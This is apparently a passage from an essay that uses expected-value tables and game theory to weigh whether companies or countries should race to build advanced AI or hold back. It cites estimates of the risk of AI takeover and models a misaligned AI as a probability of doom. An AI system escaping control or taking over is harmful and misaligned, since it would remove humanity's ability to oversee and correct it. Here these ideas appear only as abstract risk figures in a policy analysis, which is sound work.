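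The example also favors racing. Its 20% risk matches the estimate in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) for a company that spends much of its lead on safety, which a racing company would not do. Greenblatt's 45% estimate for a company unwilling to do that fits better, and he put the risk at 75% if almost nobody made an effort on safety. Lifland is more pessimistic. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Lifland gives a near-full-speed race a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 40% if the leading company uses some of its lead for safety. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and they cover each plan as a whole, so they only roughly approximate c.

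The next table keeps the chance of being first by racing at 90% and varies the risks. The last row is for someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control.

| Estimate | Risk if we race | Risk if we hold back | Racing is better if restraint leaves a 70% chance and q is | Racing is better if restraint leaves an 85% chance and q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 13% | Below 0.56 | Never |
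| Greenblatt | 45% | 20% | Never | Never |
| Lifland, via Hamamoto | 75% | 60% | Never | Never |
| Optimist | 3% | 2% | Below 0.94 | Below 0.80 |

So an optimist can reasonably want to race, but someone who shares Greenblatt's or Lifland's fears can't justify racing by pointing to a bad rival, at least while q is between 0 and 1. On Greenblatt's numbers, restraint would still be the better choice even if it cut our chance of being first to 62% and the rival's victory were worth nothing.

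w can fall much further for a company because its rivals are so close behind. Suppose racing gives a company a 50% chance of being first, restraint gives it only 20%, and the risks are the same as in the worked example. Racing is better if q is below about 0.75. The company's closest rival is probably another American company. If that rival would use AI equally well and also had a 20% risk of losing control, q would be 0.8 and restraint would be slightly better. With a 30% risk, q would be 0.7 and racing would be slightly better. A company that races because it thinks its rivals are careless therefore needs good evidence that they are more careless than it is.

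### If racing changes what the rival does

So far we have assumed that q is the same whether or not we race. But racing may make the rival cut its safety work, which would lower q. Suppose q, the value of the rival's victory, is 0.5 if we hold back. If racing doesn't change q, racing is slightly better than restraint, at 0.77 compared with 0.759. If racing lowers q to 0.3, the value of racing falls to 0.75 and restraint is better.

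This effect is limited because a racing country expects only a 10% chance of losing. Even if racing made the rival's victory worthless, racing would still be better whenever that victory would be worth less than 0.37 under restraint.

Racing is harder to justify if the rival speeds up too. If that reduces our chance of being first from 90% to 80%, racing is better only when q is below 0.31. If the rival also becomes careless enough to lower q by 0.1, the limit drops to 0.11.

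Restraint can also provoke a reaction, since a rival that sees a chance to overtake might speed up when we slow down. If this cut our chance of being first under restraint to 60%, racing would be better for any q below 0.66. Anyone who predicts how the rival would react to racing also has to predict how it would react to restraint.

### Whether a selfish player should race

Katja Grace has argued for years that going fast may be bad even for a player who cares only about itself. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons lowers a player's payoff by 1, and whoever has more weapons takes 10 from the other player. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

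She then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, which costs both players 10. These are one player's average payoffs:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We build | −6 | −1 |
| We hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now each player wants to do what the other does. If the chance of disaster is p, building alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, so neither player wants to build first if p is above 45%. If the rival is building anyway, holding back is better only if p is above 90%. The exact thresholds mean little because Grace made up the payoffs, but the example shows that whether the same two players are in an arms race can depend on the chance of disaster.

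*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates when building alone is worth the risk, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good. The probability of disaster, p, must be below 1/(1 + k), where k is the harm of a disaster divided by the benefit of winning. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Above the limit, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is the better strategy.

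The best reply is that a rival could break its promise. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but may not be able to build a superintelligence without releasing it. If a rival secretly built and controlled one, a country that had kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

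We can test this with the teacher's model. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and has a 20% chance of happening. Holding back is then better if there is less than about a 56% chance that the rival is secretly building. Ash is right that secret projects matter, but verification would only have to make cheating fairly unlikely. If the chance of disaster is 15%, though, the limit falls to 37%, so an agreement needs more trust when AI seems less dangerous.

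Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that a leader who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age may value winning much more than most people do. If they value it as much as they fear disaster, they will build alone at any risk below 50%. Similarly, Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, but it matters a lot to the companies' researchers and investors. So leaders may really be in an arms race even when their citizens are not.

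Game theory alone can't settle which game the United States and China are playing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. He finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. His starting payoffs already rule out the kind of trust that Katzke and Futerman hope for.

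Grace goes further and argues that restraint can be best even against a rival that is certain to race. In her example, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Our safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps us, but if we do as much of it as possible, we have no chance of being first. There is also a 5% chance that the rival spoils the outcome even with an aligned AI. If we count every other outcome as good, doing as much safety work as possible is worth about 0.91 and racing about 0.86.

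Her friends replied that the rival's values might be worse, which is a strong objection to the example. If the rival's success were worth only half as much as ours, racing would be worth about 0.65 and full safety about 0.45. Sharing safety work can make losing less bad, but giving up any chance of winning makes sense only if the rival would do nearly as well with AI as we would.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares developers to cities rushing to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She wants people to distinguish what their rivals are doing from what is good for themselves. Commenters replied that the cities share one set of walls, because a rival's misaligned AI would destroy everyone and its aligned AI would leave the losers at the rival's mercy. One concluded that a player must either race as hard as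 it can or stop the race for everyone.

That doesn't follow. The commenters are in effect setting q at 0, but even then, restraint beats racing in the worked example if it leaves us more than an 83% chance of being first. A player has more reason to want to be first when losing is terrible, but it can also lose everything by winning carelessly.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's. They allow that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they think no opponent is certain to, and that our restraint makes an opponent less likely to race.

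One of their reasons is that aligned AI would remove only one of several dangers. The winner could still face misuse of its AI, a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that bring society down, or a gradual loss of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. If five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of ruining the outcome, the total risk would be about 23%. If restraint cut each to 3%, the total would be about 14%. Including only misaligned AI in c therefore makes winning look safer than it is.

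Their payoffs support their argument less than they suggest. Once they allow for doubts about domination, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and its rival 0. On these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, although they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. Restraint is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race.

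If our racing would make the rival certain to race, restraint is better as long as the chance that the rival would race anyway is below two-thirds. If our racing would make the rival only 60% likely to race, that limit falls to 40%. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so these limits aren't real estimates. But they show that racing may make sense even if the rival is only likely to race.

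Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race was under way, citing low government investment, researchers moving freely between companies and countries, and many open-weight models. Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring, because Zhipu is planning to build AI that can improve itself. It would be hard to show that the chance of China racing is below 40% or above two-thirds.

The best reply to them is that a committed rival makes most of the danger unavoidable, so racing adds little risk and greatly improves our chances of being first. If so, racing is right. But even when the rival is certain to race, whether we should depends on how much racing improves those chances. Suppose the rival is so reckless that q is 0.1. In the worked example, racing is worth 0.73. Restraint is worth about 0.64 if it leaves us a 70% chance of being first, but about 0.75 if it leaves us an 85% chance,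 so a country well ahead of a committed racer may still do better to hold back.

The two philosophers also note that human extinction could be much worse than an opponent's domination. If so, we could be worse off if both countries race than if only the rival does. In that case, we would have no reason to race even if we were certain the rival would.

### Common errors

In the worked example, our chance of being first and staying in control is 72% with racing and 74% with restraint. Racing looks better only if we ignore control and compare the chances of being first, which are 90% with racing and 85% with restraint. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" leaves out control in the same way. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly points out that a country can finish a race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if there had been no race.

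People also treat the rival's victory as worthless without explaining why. For q to be 0, the rival would have to be certain to lose control, or its success would have to be as bad for everyone as losing control. Surveillance, censorship and a lack of elections are good reasons to set q well below 1, but they don't by themselves justify setting it to 0. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove might never have to create a good future, so it is also a mistake to assume that q is close to 1 because most people with powerful AI would eventually create one.

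Another error is to assume that the rival will act the same way whatever the United States does. Mateusz writes that a project that is profitable for the United States in isolation may not be once other countries react. Grace points out that this applies to both sides. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. When an American says that China will never stop, and a Chinese official says the same about the United States, each country may be waiting for the other to slow down.

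Finally, people judge a rival by its record but themselves by their intentions. The worked example gives our success a score of 1, which assumes that we would use the power well. If a president or a few executives might abuse it, so that our success is worth only 0.8, restraint becomes better at a q of 0.44 instead of 0.56. The risk of losing control also depends on what developers do, not on how much they worry about it. In her Time article, Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting could break the ice, but decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who may think the same about him.
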